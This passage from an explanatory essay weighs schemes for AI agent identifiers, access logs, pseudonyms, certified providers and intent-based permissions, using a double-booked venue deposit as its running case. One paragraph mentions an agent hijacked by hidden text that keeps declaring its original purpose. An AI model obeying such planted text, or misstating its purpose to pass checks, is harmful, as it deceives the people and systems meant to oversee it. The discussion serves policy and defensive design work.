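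The employee could prevent websites from linking her activity by using a different pseudonym for each one. But then websites couldn't share warnings about a harmful agent, because it would have a different name on each site. An operator blocked by one website could start again on the next with a clean record. The scheme's designer has to decide how much linking to allow, and no choice satisfies both the employee and the websites.

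The intermediary also becomes a tempting target, since it can connect every pseudonym to a name. Legal process is often slow, especially across borders, so an agent that causes damage may be gone before a judge reads the request. In a country without independent courts, requiring a court order may not protect anyone from the government.

Another remedy limits who can read the logs and in how much detail. Chan and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail, which would work like this for the venue booking:

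| Detail | What a reader would see | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | How many deposits agents paid in June | Nobody could trace the second deposit, and a total for a small firm might still describe one person |
| Records without names | All six steps of task 881, with the employee's name removed | The date, the venues and the number of guests might identify the conference, and so the employee |
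| Full records | Everything, including her name and messages | The reader learns more than the dispute requires |

Another proposal is to limit how many records a reader can see. A reader might get the whole archive, the results of an approved search, or, with a good reason, a particular record. When a request concerns a named user, an independent adjudicator could judge the reason. The proposal cites the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which collects identifying information only from traders above a certain size and uses it to add up each trader's accounts.

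Such limits work on readers who follow the rules but do little against a thief, a dishonest administrator, or a later government that changes the law, because the full record still exists. Deleting the record early is the only complete protection, but it also protects an operator whose agent did something wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that users or their representatives could hold the data through a trust and decide how others may use it. This would reduce the provider's power, but the trust would have to deal with users who refuse to release evidence against themselves.

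The provider could also run the search itself and hand over only the matching session, as in the canary protocol. The provider would still have access to everyone's text, and outsiders could not easily check a report that nothing matched. A provider has a particular reason to search badly when its own tests caused the harm. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about a break-in it had already found in its own records. The search would also miss customers with no-logging contracts.

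### If only certified providers' agents are admitted

Suppose most banks decided to accept only agents from five certified companies. Someone who ran her own agent, perhaps because she objected to being logged, would have to give it up or do without a bank. Chan and colleagues describe several ways this would give the certified companies power over users. The companies could record far more than they need, for their own purposes or because a government told them to. Their agents might work poorly in a language with few speakers, and people who used that language couldn't switch to an agent that worked well. The companies might also gain influence over the regulator that certifies them. If one of the five had a serious fault, it would affect a large part of the economy.

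Concentration can also happen without a rule. The OpenID Foundation's *How we got here* describes how OpenID, introduced in 2005, let people log in anywhere with a web address of their own and no gatekeeper. Almost nobody used it, because typing the address was too much trouble. Three or four companies now vouch for most consumer logins. Software can send a long address easily, so agents might make a scheme like OpenID more practical. But websites would still have to choose to trust an unfamiliar address, and a famous company's name would make that decision easier.

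Chan and colleagues take Let's Encrypt as a model for keeping the market open. This non-profit automatically issues free certificates to websites, and it did much to spread encrypted connections. A similar body could issue identifiers to anyone's agent, and free software could attach them. The person with her own agent would then meet the bank's requirement without signing up with one of the five companies.

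A free automatic certificate can't establish much, though. Let's Encrypt checks whether the applicant controls a web address, not whether the owner is honest. A certificate for agents on the same terms would let the bank recognise a returning agent, but a fraudster could get one as easily as anybody else, and get another after the bank blocked the first. Verifying each applicant's legal identity would make the certificate more useful but also more expensive, and would make the certifier another gatekeeper with a list of names. The bank could still choose to trust only the five large companies.

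Governments could reduce the harm by requiring identifiers in fewer places. Chan and colleagues give priority to services that handle dangerous materials, such as laboratories that work with pathogens, and to businesses over private users. This would exempt most personal agents, but it would also give businesses a reason to present their agents as personal, and it wouldn't help victims of private users' agents. Voluntary standards would be even less restrictive and would show where identifiers help before they became compulsory, but malicious operators wouldn't adopt them.

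Courts could encourage people to use identifiers and logs without excluding those who don't. Under this proposal, a user may run her own agent without an identifier, but if the agent causes harm, a court considers whether she took the recommended measures. American health-privacy law already lets regulators take certain good practices into account when they set fines, and a 2023 US strategy proposed shielding companies from private lawsuits if they follow good cybersecurity practice. In the venue case, if venue B claimed damages, the firm could show its logs and ask for a smaller penalty.

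Reducing liability for operators who keep good records has two weaknesses. It gives no incentive to operators who expect to stay hidden, because a court can't reduce the liability of someone it can't identify, and these operators gain more by leaving no records. It could also reward record-keeping that doesn't prevent harm. The firm's records of the double booking were complete, but they didn't prevent the second deposit. If good records gave the firm full protection, venue B would bear a loss it couldn't have avoided. A modest reduction in the penalty would be easier to defend than immunity.

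### Is identity the wrong thing to check?

Some critics think these schemes focus on the wrong question. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don't care* (2026) criticises identity and access management (IAM) software, which companies use to manage logins and permissions. Its suppliers tend to treat an agent like a new employee, with a profile, regular reviews and a formal departure. But some agents exist for seconds, so companies end up reviewing the access rights of agents that have already gone. The article recommends checking at every step what the agent may do right now, in this context, and on whose behalf. Reyzelman (2026) similarly objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer for agents shows who is requesting access but not whether to grant it.

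The double booking supports them, since the second payment passed every identity check. A permission to pay one deposit for one conference, which the authorisation server withdrew after its first use, might have stopped it. (The agent would then have had to ask the employee what to do about the slow confirmation.)

Permissions can also depend on intent. An agent declares its purpose, and the system grants access only while the agent's actions fit that purpose. Apelblat, in *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, gives the example of two agents that use the same cloud service, one to observe it and the other to change it. Both might get the same broad access if permissions depended only on identity and a fixed role, but their stated purposes would let the system distinguish them. Apelblat runs a company that sells security for agents, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

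A declared purpose is only as reliable as whoever declares it. Booking-7 could truthfully have declared both times that it was paying a deposit for the conference. An agent hijacked by hidden text could keep declaring its original purpose, and the system would have to detect the change from its behaviour. Limits on authority are more dependable because they don't require anyone to work out an agent's purpose.

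Apelblat's scheme still uses identity to establish who owns the agent and who is accountable for it, while intent helps to decide whether to allow an action. A permission check can prevent harm, but when it fails, somebody has to find the agent, stop it and bill the right person, and a list of permitted actions doesn't help with that. Even the question that Help Net Security prefers includes "on whose behalf", which is about identity, although a pseudonym may be enough to answer it.

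The objection about short-lived agents applies to company directories but hardly to logging an instance number with each step, because nobody has to review or update that number after the agent ends.
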